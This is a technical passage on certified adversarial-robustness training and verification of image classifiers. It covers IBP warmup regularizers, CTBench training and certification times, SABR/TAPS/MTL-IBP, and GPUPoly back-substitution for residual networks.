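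*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) quantifies this limitation. It defines tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains every possible output, divided by the width of the IBP box. For a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons and random weights, expected tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as the smallest box. Tightness falls exponentially with depth, and rescaling the weights can't raise it, because both boxes change by the same factor.

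Training on interval bounds makes them tighter. On a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.977 after IBP training and 0.007 after adversarial training. Better starting weights can make the early epochs more stable, but the network still has to learn weights that give tight interval bounds.

### The correction for residual connections

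The derivation assumes a plain network. With skip connections, each residual addition still doubles the average width, so three additions widen the intervals eightfold. The 16 blocks of a ResNet-34 would widen them by a factor of about 65,000, even if every layer inside the blocks had a gain of 1.

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues remove the doubling by halving the weights after each addition, which has the same effect as averaging the two branches instead of adding them. The interval bounds still don't account for cancellation between the branches. In the block y = x − 0.5x, with x in [−1, 1], halving the result gives a true range of [−0.25, 0.25] but an interval of [−0.75, 0.75], which is three times as wide as the true range. A shorter schedule doesn't change this, since training uses the same interval arithmetic at every addition.

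### Why training switches neurons off

Suppose the interval before a ReLU is [1, 3]. The neuron is active and passes on an interval of width 2. If training shifts the interval down by 4, to [−3, −1], the neuron always outputs zero, so its output interval has zero width. Inactive neurons therefore tighten the bounds for every later layer, and gradient descent on the interval loss favors creating them.

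An inactive neuron contributes nothing to classification, and no gradient passes through it to the weights before it. If too many neurons become inactive early in training, the network loses capacity that it may not recover. Shi and colleagues found that a shorter warmup made the imbalance worse, which helps explain why shortening the schedule alone had not worked well.

Batch normalization counters the drift by subtracting a mean from each neuron's input and dividing by a standard deviation, before a learned scale and shift. Shi and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation from unperturbed images and apply the same operation to both ends of the interval. Subtracting the mean moves the intervals back towards zero, so fewer stay entirely on the negative side. They tested the two operations separately on the seven-layer network, with 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

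| Batch normalization | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| Subtract the mean only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
| Divide by the standard deviation only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

With full batch normalization, the share of active neurons almost triples and verified error falls by more than four points, though three quarters of the neurons are still inactive.

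Unstable neurons make up about 2.1% of the network without batch normalization and 2.8% with it, so the increase that Wong and colleagues warned about hardly matters here.

However, batch normalization interferes with IBP initialization. The formula for σ ignores it, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing by a standard deviation below 1 widens the intervals, and the very small starting weights make such standard deviations likely. In the seven-layer network, the interval width was far from stable even with the new starting weights. In the first epoch, the average interval at the last layer was about 12 million times as wide as at the input with the old weights, and about 105,000 times as wide with the new ones (assuming the published logarithms are natural). By the fourth epoch, these factors were about 147,000 and 76,000, so the advantage of the new weights had shrunk from more than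 a hundredfold to about twofold.

### Two penalties during the warmup

Shi and colleagues add two terms to the loss, called regularizers, to keep both problems under control while the radius grows. The first penalizes wide intervals. If Δ₀ is the average width at the input and Δᵢ the average width before the ReLU in layer i, then for a network with m hidden layers

L_tightness = (1/τm) × sum over layers of max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ)

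The tolerance τ is 0.5, so a layer has no penalty until its average interval is more than twice as wide as the input interval. At ten times the input width, Δ₀/Δᵢ is 0.1, and the layer contributes (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8 before the average over layers. A layer's penalty stays below 1 however wide its intervals get, so no single layer can dominate the rest of the loss.

The second regularizer balances active and inactive neurons through the centres of their intervals. For each layer, α is the sum of the centres of active neurons divided by the sum for inactive neurons, with the sign reversed to make it positive. A second ratio, β, compares the two groups' contributions to the variance of the centres:

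L_relu = (1/τm) × sum over layers of [max(0, τ − min(α, 1/α)) + max(0, τ − min(β, 1/β))]

If the active centres add up to 2 and the inactive ones to −10, α is 0.2 and its part of the layer's penalty is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This part is zero when α is between 0.5 and 2. Because α depends on how far the centres in each group are from zero as well as how many there are, a layer can avoid this part of the penalty even with far more inactive neurons than active ones.

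The full training loss is

L = L_rob + λ(L_tightness + L_relu), with λ = λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target)

where L_rob is the ordinary interval loss. The weight λ falls to zero as the radius reaches its target, and the rest of training uses the interval loss alone. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Shi and colleagues set λ₀ to 0.5 throughout. Doubling it changed the verified error by less than 0.2 points in one test, while values of 0.1 and 2 raised it by about one point.

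### Which changes lowered the error

The best schedule for CIFAR-10 has one clean epoch, 80 epochs of growing radius and 79 at the target radius. A faster schedule has 1, 20 and 49 epochs in the same phases. To separate the effects of the changes, Shi and colleagues trained the seven-layer network five times in each of these settings. The table gives average verified errors at 8/255.

| Setting | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
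|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, no batch normalization | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalization after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalization after every hidden layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| The same, with IBP initialization | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| The same, with both regularizers but old starting weights | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| All changes together | 68.81% | 65.58% |

At 160 epochs, adding batch normalization to one more layer, the fully connected layer before the output, gives the largest single gain, lowering verified error by 2.2 points. IBP initialization on its own raises the error slightly, perhaps because it shrinks the network's ordinary activations while training is still close to standard training. Combined with the regularizers, it lowers the error by about 0.8 points.

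The regularizers in turn appear to depend on batch normalization. Without it, the network with the other changes had a verified error of 69.91%, no better than the 69.43% of plain IBP. Shi and colleagues explain that without batch normalization, training can satisfy the tightness regularizer by shrinking all the values in the network, which makes the intervals narrower but not more accurate.

Xu and colleagues had used the version with batch normalization after convolutions only, and their IBP training gave 69.56%, apparently on the old 2,000-epoch schedule. Here, plain IBP on that version reached 69.21% in 160 epochs, without any of the new methods. The two studies differ in other settings, but the comparison suggests that plain IBP gained little from the extra 1,840 epochs.

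Training with linear bounds did need the extra epochs. Even with batch normalization after every hidden layer, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion had a verified error of 69.67% on the 160-epoch schedule, compared with 66.62% after 2,000 epochs in the earlier study. The new initialization and regularizers made no significant difference to CROWN-IBP. Its bounds are already tighter, and in one test it left about 19% of neurons active without any regularizer.

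### Errors and training times by architecture

The headline verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 65.03%, from the best of the five runs with all changes. The average of 65.58% is the fairer summary, although earlier studies had published single runs. Both errors are lower than the best results of Xu and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues reached 65.08% at about the same time, with 3,200 epochs and a tighter verifier.

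On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, the seven-layer network reached a verified error of 82.36% in 80 epochs, compared with an earlier best of 84.14% in 800. Plain IBP with full batch normalization reached 82.84% on the same schedule, so most of the improvement came without the new initialization or regularizers. The results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because Shi and colleagues kept the images at 64 × 64 pixels and the earlier study cropped them to 56 × 56.

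The supplement gives estimated training times for three architectures on a single RTX 2080 Ti. The last column gives the verified error, averaged across runs for CIFAR-10 and from a single run for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Seconds per epoch, standard | Seconds per epoch, warmup with regularizers | Seconds per epoch, full radius | Total hours | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
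| CIFAR-10, plain | 30.0 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 2.6 | 65.58% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 43.7 | 134.7 | 114.7 | 5.5 | 65.91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 38.7 | 129.6 | 102.7 | 5.2 | 66.91% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, plain | 282.2 | 500.4 | 431.4 | 9.8 | 82.45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 270.2 | 464.6 | 399.8 | 9.1 | 82.49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNeXt | 197.2 | 626.3 | 430.5 | 10.2 | 85.77% |

The Tiny-ImageNet rows use a schedule in which the radius grows for 10 epochs. The 82.36% result used 20 such epochs, which would add about 12 minutes.

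On CIFAR-10, the regularizers lengthen total training by 9% to 13% compared with plain IBP. The residual networks take about twice as long to train as the plain network. A full-radius epoch on the ResNeXt takes 2.7 times as long as an epoch of standard training, about the same ratio as on the WideResNet. Neither residual network justifies the extra hours on this dataset. The WideResNet's verified error is 0.3 points higher than the plain network's, which is about the size of the variation between runs, and the ResNeXt's is 1.3 points higher.

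The WideResNet led by more than three points on Tiny-ImageNet in the earlier study but only draws level here. It was at a disadvantage in this comparison, though, because Shi and colleagues used a version five times smaller to save time. ResNeXt gained the most from the new method on Tiny-ImageNet, about 1.4 points over plain IBP, compared with 0.5 for the plain network. Its intervals had also exploded most severely at the start, so the larger gain fits the explanation.

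### The claimed saving of 20 to 60 times

Shi and colleagues say their method cuts total GPU time for training by a factor of 20 to 60. It takes 9,512 seconds on one GPU. They count 52,362 seconds on each of four GPUs for the method of Xu and colleagues, which is 22 times as much GPU time. The ratio is 38 for CROWN-IBP without loss fusion and 58 for the version from Lyu and colleagues that uses the most GPU time. For the old IBP schedule of 3,200 epochs it is 17, slightly below the claimed range.

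These ratios mix different networks and, for Xu and colleagues, different graphics cards. They also count an hour on four cards as four hours on one, although splitting work across cards usually loses some efficiency. The per-epoch times allow a cleaner estimate. On the single RTX 2080 Ti, the 2,000-epoch schedule would take about 35 hours: 100 clean epochs at 30.0 seconds each, 800 with linear bounds at 78.5 and 1,100 with intervals at 54.8. That is 13 times as long as the new method takes, and the new method's shorter schedule explains nearly all of the difference.

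### Warmup length in later work

Warmup length still mattered with the new method. Going from 70 to 160 epochs, with most of the added epochs in the warmup, lowered the plain network's verified error by 3.2 points. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP automatically in 2026, they found better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy with longer warmups than earlier work had used. At 8/255, one tuned network had almost the same certified accuracy as the best run of Shi and colleagues (35.09% against 34.97%), but its clean accuracy was 3.7 points higher.

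Kaulen and colleagues also list the 2021 study among those that tuned their settings on the test set, which tends to inflate published accuracies. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, test results were almost always worse. The tightness and balance regularizers have nevertheless become standard, and the leading methods of 2026 still use them, usually on the same seven-layer network.

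The evidence for deep residual networks is still limited, since none of the networks here has more than six residual blocks. When Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, while wider networks kept improving. Fewer epochs would make a ResNet-34 much faster to train, but these experiments give little reason to expect the extra depth to raise its certified accuracy.

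## CTBench: measured training and certification times

With the short warmup, plain interval training takes a few hours on one graphics card. Later leading methods kept the short schedule and its regularizers but added a PGD attack to every batch. The attack improves accuracy but lengthens training and leaves more work for the verifier. Mao and colleagues measured both effects for six certified training methods in CTBench, a library that runs every method with the same code and verifier, using carefully tuned settings.

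CTBench contains no residual networks, but its standard seven-layer network has about 230,000 neurons on CIFAR-10, roughly twice as many as the 2018 residual network of Wong and colleagues. CTBench's times are therefore a useful guide to how long current methods take on networks of that size, though not on networks as deep as a ResNet-34.

### Attacks combined with interval bounds

Training on interval bounds for the whole input box keeps the intervals narrow but greatly reduces the network's accuracy. SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP each use an attack to replace part of the interval calculation or reduce its influence. This recovers some accuracy, but the training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

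SABR's small box has radius λε and surrounds the input found by a PGD attack. For the two-neuron network from the first section, with input (2, 1) and ε = 1, the true minimum of the margin is 1, and intervals over the full box gave −1. If the attack ends at (1, 0) and λ is 0.1, the small box is centred at (1.1, 0.1) to stay inside the allowed region, and the interval bound for the margin there is 0.8. If the attack had made no progress and stayed at (2, 1), the bound would have been 2.6, far above the true minimum.

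MTL-IBP weights its two losses with a coefficient τ:

L = (1 − τ) × L_PGD + τ × L_IBP

In the same example, the loss at the attacked input is 0.31 and the interval loss is 1.31. On CIFAR-10, CTBench uses τ = 0.01 at 2/255, which gives a weighted sum of 0.32, and τ = 0.5 at 8/255, which gives 0.81. SABR's λ also rises, from 0.1 to 0.7, so both methods depend much more on intervals at the larger radius.

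TAPS splits the network in two. It passes intervals through the first part, then runs an attack inside the resulting box of neuron values to look for the worst output of the second part. The intervals overestimate the range of values and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for every class. A variant called STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

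### Cost per batch

Mao and colleagues list the time each method takes to train on one batch. M is the total number of attack steps across all restarts, and K is the number of classes. For TAPS, t is the part of the standard training time T spent on the first part of the network.

| Method | Time per batch |
|---|---|
| Standard training | T |
| PGD | (M + 1)T |
| IBP | 2T |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T |
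| SABR | (M + 2)T |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) |
| STAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) + (M + 1)T |

The entry for MTL-IBP seems to be one T too low. By the same count, the PGD loss takes (M + 1)T and the interval loss takes 2T. MTL-IBP needs both, so its total should be (M + 3)T.

The factor K makes computation grow with the number of classes again, a dependence that loss fusion had removed from CROWN-IBP. TAPS limits the added computation by keeping the second part of the network short. This part has only one ReLU layer on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it has five of the network's six ReLU layers.

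### Training and certification times

Mao and colleagues trained and certified the CIFAR-10 networks for 8/255 on a single RTX 2080 Ti, and the networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 on a single NVIDIA L4. The verifier had at most 1,000 seconds per image in every setting. The table converts their published seconds to hours. Times are comparable within a setting, and between CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the times in the 8/255 columns were measured on a different card.

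| Method | Training, 2/255 | Certification, 2/255 | Training, 8/255 | Certification, 8/255 | Training, Tiny-ImageNet | Certification, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3.3 | 36 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 19 | 1.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 | 53 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 56 | 3.6 |
| SABR | 6.7 | 44 | 11 | 18 | 31 | 5.0 |
| TAPS | 31 | 31 | 9.2 | 11 | 78 | 4.2 |
| STAPS | 13 | 83 | 28 | 12 | 92 | 7.2 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 75 | 6.1 | 16 | 42 | 1.4 |

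At 2/255, IBP took 12,000 seconds to train (160 epochs of 75 seconds each), and its published certification time is 130,000 seconds. MTL-IBP took 36,000 seconds to train and 270,000 to certify. At 8/255, certification also took longer than training for all six methods except CROWN-IBP and STAPS. On Tiny-ImageNet, certification took much less time than training for every method. Training takes longer there because the dataset has twice as many images, each with four times as many pixels. The verifier also has fewer images to check, because these networks classify only 27% to 36% of images correctly.

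CTBench includes no time for standard training, so the slowdown from certified training has to be estimated. If IBP takes twice as long as standard training (2T), an epoch of standard training would take about 23 seconds at 8/255. Shi and colleagues measured 30 seconds for their seven-layer network on the same card model with different code, so the estimate is at least plausible.

### Attacks took less time than the formulas predict

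Dividing each method's training time by IBP's in the same setting can test the formulas. By default, the attacks use three restarts, with one to ten steps each.

| Setting | Attack steps M | PGD, formula | PGD, measured | SABR, formula | SABR, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 30 | 15.5 | 7.1 | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 15 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 24 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
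| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30 | 15.5 | 5.8 | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The formulas are much more accurate when there are few attack steps or none. For CROWN-IBP, the formula gives twice the training time of IBP, and the measured ratio was 1.9 to 3.0. MTL-IBP uses a one-step attack everywhere except at 2/255. With three restarts, its formula gives 2.5 times the training time of IBP, or 3.0 times with the missing T added, and the measured ratio was 2.0 to 3.2. The largest error is for TAPS at 2/255. Nearly all of the network is in the second part there, so the formula gives more than 100 times the training time of IBP, while the measured ratio was nine.

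Mao and colleagues don't explain the gap. An attack step needs no gradients for the weights, which might save a third of the work. At 8/255 this would lower the prediction for PGD from 15.5 to 10.5, still almost twice the measured ratio. The restarts may account for most of the rest. M counts them as if they ran one after another, but the program could process them together as one larger batch or skip images on which an earlier attempt had already fooled the network. Counting the steps of a single attempt gives PGD ratios that are closer overall, though a little low: 5.5 against a measured 7.1 and 3.0 against 4.2 for the two MNIST settings, 5.5 against 5.8 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 1.0 against 1.5 for Tiny-ImageNet.

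At 2/255, even a single attempt would give a ratio of 4.5, about twice the measured 2.3. The published PGD time of 28,000 seconds may be wrong. CTBench also includes EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training with the same formula for training time. EDAC took about twice as long as PGD in the other four settings but 4.6 times as long at 2/255. If PGD had taken half as long as EDAC here too, its time would be 65,000 seconds, or 5.4 times IBP's. But an error in the PGD time wouldn't explain why SABR's ratio is just as low at 2/255.

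On CIFAR-10, certified training with a 24- or 30-step attack takes perhaps two to four times as long as plain IBP, far less than the formulas predict. The formulas are safer as upper estimates for a larger network, especially if its batches already fully use the GPU.

### Undecided images and certification time

CTBench certifies each image with the fastest method that succeeds. It tries interval bounds first, then CROWN-IBP, and passes only the remaining images to MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The first figure for unstable neurons comes from sampling and the second from interval bounds. Undecided images are those that MN-BaB could neither certify nor show to be non-robust. The figures for them were calculated from the published accuracies.

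| Training method | Unstable neurons | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97–1.26% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16–1.69% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 17 |
| TAPS | 1.00–1.68% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 135 |
| STAPS | 1.32–2.64% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 188 |
| SABR | 1.37–2.82% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 195 |
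| MTL-IBP | 1.53–3.42% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 328 |

Networks with more unstable neurons generally leave more images undecided. In a network of 230,000 neurons, the sampled shares come to about 2,200 unstable neurons per image for IBP and 3,500 for MTL-IBP. With 1,300 more neurons that it may have to split, the verifier can fail to decide many more images within 1,000 seconds. CROWN-IBP and TAPS have almost the same interval-based share of unstable neurons but very different numbers of undecided images, so the share alone doesn't determine how difficult verification is.

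Undecided images appear to take up nearly all of the certification time. At 8/255, the number of undecided images times the 1,000-second limit is within about a fifth of the published total for every method. MTL-IBP, for example, has 61 undecided images and a total of 56,000 seconds.

The same calculation raises doubts about three of the published certification times. At 2/255, it gives 11,000 seconds for IBP and 17,000 for CROWN-IBP, but the published totals are 130,000 and 190,000. For MTL-IBP on Tiny-ImageNet, it gives 76,000 seconds, but the published total is 5,100. An error in the power of ten would explain all three. If so, certifying the IBP network at 2/255 took 3.6 hours, about as long as training it. Certifying the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 would then have taken about 20 times as long as certifying the IBP network, whereas the published figures imply only twice as long. Certification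 on Tiny-ImageNet would still be shorter than training.

If most of the certification time goes to images that reach the time limit, a lower limit should save most of that time and lose few certificates. This agrees with the savings Kaulen and colleagues found with a 100-second limit. A different verifier wouldn't have helped much. When Mao and colleagues ran both MN-BaB and OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

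When verified with intervals alone, the MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 0.62% and the IBP network 54.22%. With CROWN-IBP as the verifier, the figures are 23.31% and 54.57%. Much of the progress since 2021 at this radius thus depends on a complete verifier that can handle the network. For residual networks too large for branch and bound, plain IBP would be the better training method.

### What the extra hours gain

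The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy for the same networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
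| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP took three times as long to train as IBP and gained eight points of certified accuracy and 11 of clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took about twice as long as IBP and gained eight points of certified accuracy and nine of clean accuracy. TAPS at 2/255 took three times as long to train as MTL-IBP and was less accurate on both measures.

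At 8/255, five of the six methods have certified accuracies within 0.3 points of each other. These differences mean little, because Mao and colleagues trained every network with three random seeds and found standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.6 points. MTL-IBP's longer training does raise clean accuracy by almost six points. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At 8/255, none of the six networks could be certified on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, compared with the 766 expected if their failures were independent.

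### Why the benchmark uses a seven-layer network

Mao and colleagues chose the network because Shi and colleagues had found it better than the alternatives, and because nearly all later papers used it, which makes published results comparable. The original evidence that it was better than residual networks was weaker than this suggests, because the WideResNet's verified error was almost the same as the plain network's. A stronger argument against depth is that interval bounds lose precision exponentially as layers are added, which is also why TAPS splits the network.

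Mao and colleagues doubled the stride of the last convolution on Tiny-ImageNet to reduce computation, even though the network has only seven layers. A ResNet-34 with a million neurons would need far more memory per image, and its batches might not fit on one GPU.

CTBench fixes a fault in earlier code that matters for networks of that size. When a program splits a batch to save memory, batch normalization may use the mean and standard deviation of each piece, which are less reliable than those of the full batch. CTBench first computes both for the full batch. The extra forward passes add little to the computation for a certified batch.

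### Evaluation, teachers and random seeds in 2026

Kaulen and colleagues argue that single results are a poor way to compare methods, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They instead search for a Pareto front, the set of configurations in which neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. Their automated search trains 300 networks per benchmark. They score these networks with incomplete verifiers to save time, and run αβ-CROWN only on selected networks from the front.

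With this tuning, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, both about three to four points higher than in CTBench. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP improved from 67.60% to 76.33% clean accuracy and from 57.11% to 60.94% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP without loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better, which suggests that the looser bounds from fusion reduce accuracy somewhat. The extra computation is manageable with ten classes.

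At CTBench's ten hours per network on an L4, the search's 300 MTL-IBP runs would take 3,000 hours, more than twice the 1,311 hours Kaulen and colleagues needed to verify the selected MTL-IBP networks. The actual search time was probably lower, since they allowed no restarts in the attacks. For a residual network that takes a day to train, a search of this size would take most of a year on one card.

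CTBench also tested five-layer, nine-layer, narrower and wider versions of the standard seven-layer network at 2/255, with a limit of 300 seconds. The wider seven-layer network did best overall, and the standard seven-layer network and a few five-layer ones also reached the fronts. CTBench does not mention the nine-layer network among the successes, but it warns that the short limit may favour smaller networks.

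*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, a method that aims to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in certified training. CC-Dist starts with an adversarially trained network, the teacher. It then trains a second network, the student, with a certified loss plus a penalty for differences between the two networks' values just before the final layer. The certified loss, CC-IBP, resembles MTL-IBP but averages the attack and interval margins instead of the corresponding losses.

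The teacher is almost impossible to certify. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, a verifier proved one teacher robust on 1.2% of the first 500 test images and its student on 64.4%. Over six runs per setting, using the teacher improved the student's average accuracies.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
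| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better tuning can apparently help about as much as a teacher, since one of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy without a teacher.

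De Palma ran each experiment on a single GPU but used six GPU models across the experiments, so the reported times are only a rough guide. Training took from about five hours on CIFAR-10 to four days on the downscaled ImageNet. With a limit of 600 seconds per image, verification took under eight hours on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and about 12 days on the downscaled ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images. The main results all use the seven-layer network for both teacher and student. De Palma also reports that the method works on another architecture with a different activation function.

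Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, used small residual networks with four layers and ordinary training. They trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in random seed, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy. They then used αβ-CROWN to try to certify 100 images per network, with five minutes per image on a quarter of an H100. At a radius of 0.007, αβ-CROWN certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. On photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

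Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements in certified robustness are unconvincing. They list 11 papers that report gains of up to 9.85 points without confidence intervals, including the ones that introduced CROWN-IBP and SABR. But those two papers trained their networks for certification, and such networks vary far less. The largest standard deviation in certified accuracy over three seeds in any CTBench setting was 0.68 points. CTBench's MNIST radii were 0.1 and 0.3, at least 14 times the radius at which the ordinary networks varied so much.

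The large variation probably comes as much from the verifier as from the networks' actual robustness. Ordinary training doesn't limit the number of unstable neurons, so small differences between networks can determine whether the verifier finishes in five minutes. Le and Cao's advice to report confidence intervals is still sound for certified training, where many claimed gains at 8/255 are smaller than half a point.

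## GPUPoly: linear-bound verification of large residual networks

The most accurate networks in CTBench need a tight verifier for certification, since interval bounds alone certify fewer than 1% of images for MTL-IBP. In 2020, no such verifier could handle a residual network as large as ResNet-34. GPUPoly, from the ETH Zurich group that built DiffAI, was the first to compute tight linear bounds for a network that large, and it ran on a single graphics card.

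*Neural Network Robustness Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version of GPUPoly. On a ResNet-34 with 967,000 neurons, trained with DiffAI to be certifiable, GPUPoly proved 114 of 174 correctly classified images robust at a radius of 8/255, in an average of 59 seconds each. The final version of the paper, retitled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, reports a much shorter time of 34.5 milliseconds for a network of this size.

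### Back-substitution

GPUPoly uses the bounds of DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). For every neuron, DeepPoly stores a numerical lower bound l, a numerical upper bound u, and two linear expressions in earlier neurons that bound the neuron's value from below and above. After an affine layer, both expressions are the layer's formula. For an unstable ReLU, they are the lower and upper lines that CROWN uses. Keeping both possible lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, would be more precise, but the number of expressions could grow very quickly as DeepPoly combined them in later layers.

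These lines depend on l and u, so DeepPoly needs good numerical bounds before every ReLU layer. It computes them by back-substitution, which replaces each neuron in an expression with that neuron's linear expression, layer by layer, until only the input is left. For an upper bound, it replaces neurons that have positive coefficients with their upper expressions and neurons that have negative coefficients with their lower expressions. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

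A small network from Singh and colleagues shows the steps. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], the hidden neurons are h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and a ReLU turns them into z₁ and z₂. The next layer computes p = z₁ + z₂. Both hidden neurons lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line for each ReLU is z ≤ 0.5h + 1. Back-substitution then gives

p ≤ 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2

p ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2

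p ≤ 3

The terms in x₂ cancel in the second line. Intervals would have given 4, the sum of the maximum values of z₁ and z₂. The true maximum is 2.

The arithmetic of back-substitution resembles the backward pass of Wong and Kolter. Every neuron that feeds a ReLU needs its own pass, as in the full backward analysis described earlier. *ConstraintFlow*, which presents a 2024 language for writing such verifiers, also treats back-substitution as the most computationally intensive step of DeepPoly. For L affine layers of N neurons each, Müller and colleagues give DeepPoly's worst-case complexity as O(L²N³), compared with O(LN²) for interval analysis.

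### Splitting and rejoining at a residual block

The original DeepPoly program did not support residual layers. GPUPoly handles them as Wong and colleagues did, by adding the two branches' coefficients at the point where the branches split.

Suppose the small network above is one branch of a residual block and a skip connection carries x₁ around it, so that the block computes y = x₁ − p. To find a lower bound for y, GPUPoly starts with a coefficient of 1 on the skip connection and −1 on p. The skip connection contributes x₁. The other branch contributes −(x₁ + 2), because p is at most x₁ + 2. The sum is

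y ≥ x₁ − x₁ − 2 = −2

If the program had converted the branches to numbers before adding them, it would have computed a lower bound of −1 − 3 = −4. The true minimum is −1, so back-substitution reduces the error from 3 to 1 here.

In a convolutional block, the two branches also cover different areas of the image. If an expression refers to a 3 × 3 window at the end of the block, two 3 × 3 convolutions widen it to 7 × 7 at the start, while an identity skip connection leaves it at 3 × 3. GPUPoly aligns the small window within the large one and adds the coefficients that refer to the same neurons. If neither window contained the other, GPUPoly could use a rectangular window that covers both, but this case did not arise in the networks tested.

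GPUPoly processes the two branches of a residual block one after the other. This takes extra memory because it must keep the coefficients from the end of the block while it processes the first branch, then keep that branch's result while it processes the second. A back-substitution that starts inside a branch follows only that branch to the start of the block.

### Reducing 275 gigabytes to fit on one card

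A full coefficient matrix between two layers of 65,536 neurons (64 channels of 32 × 32 values) takes 17 GB, as calculated earlier, which is more than the 16 GB of memory on the Tesla V100 that Müller and colleagues used.

That figure is for one matrix in single precision. GPUPoly uses double precision, stores each coefficient as an interval to account for rounding, keeps separate coefficients for the lower and upper expressions, and must hold coefficients for both the layer it is leaving and the layer it is entering. Each of these four doubles the memory, for a total of about 275 gigabytes. For layers of 100,000 neurons, Müller and colleagues calculate 640 gigabytes.

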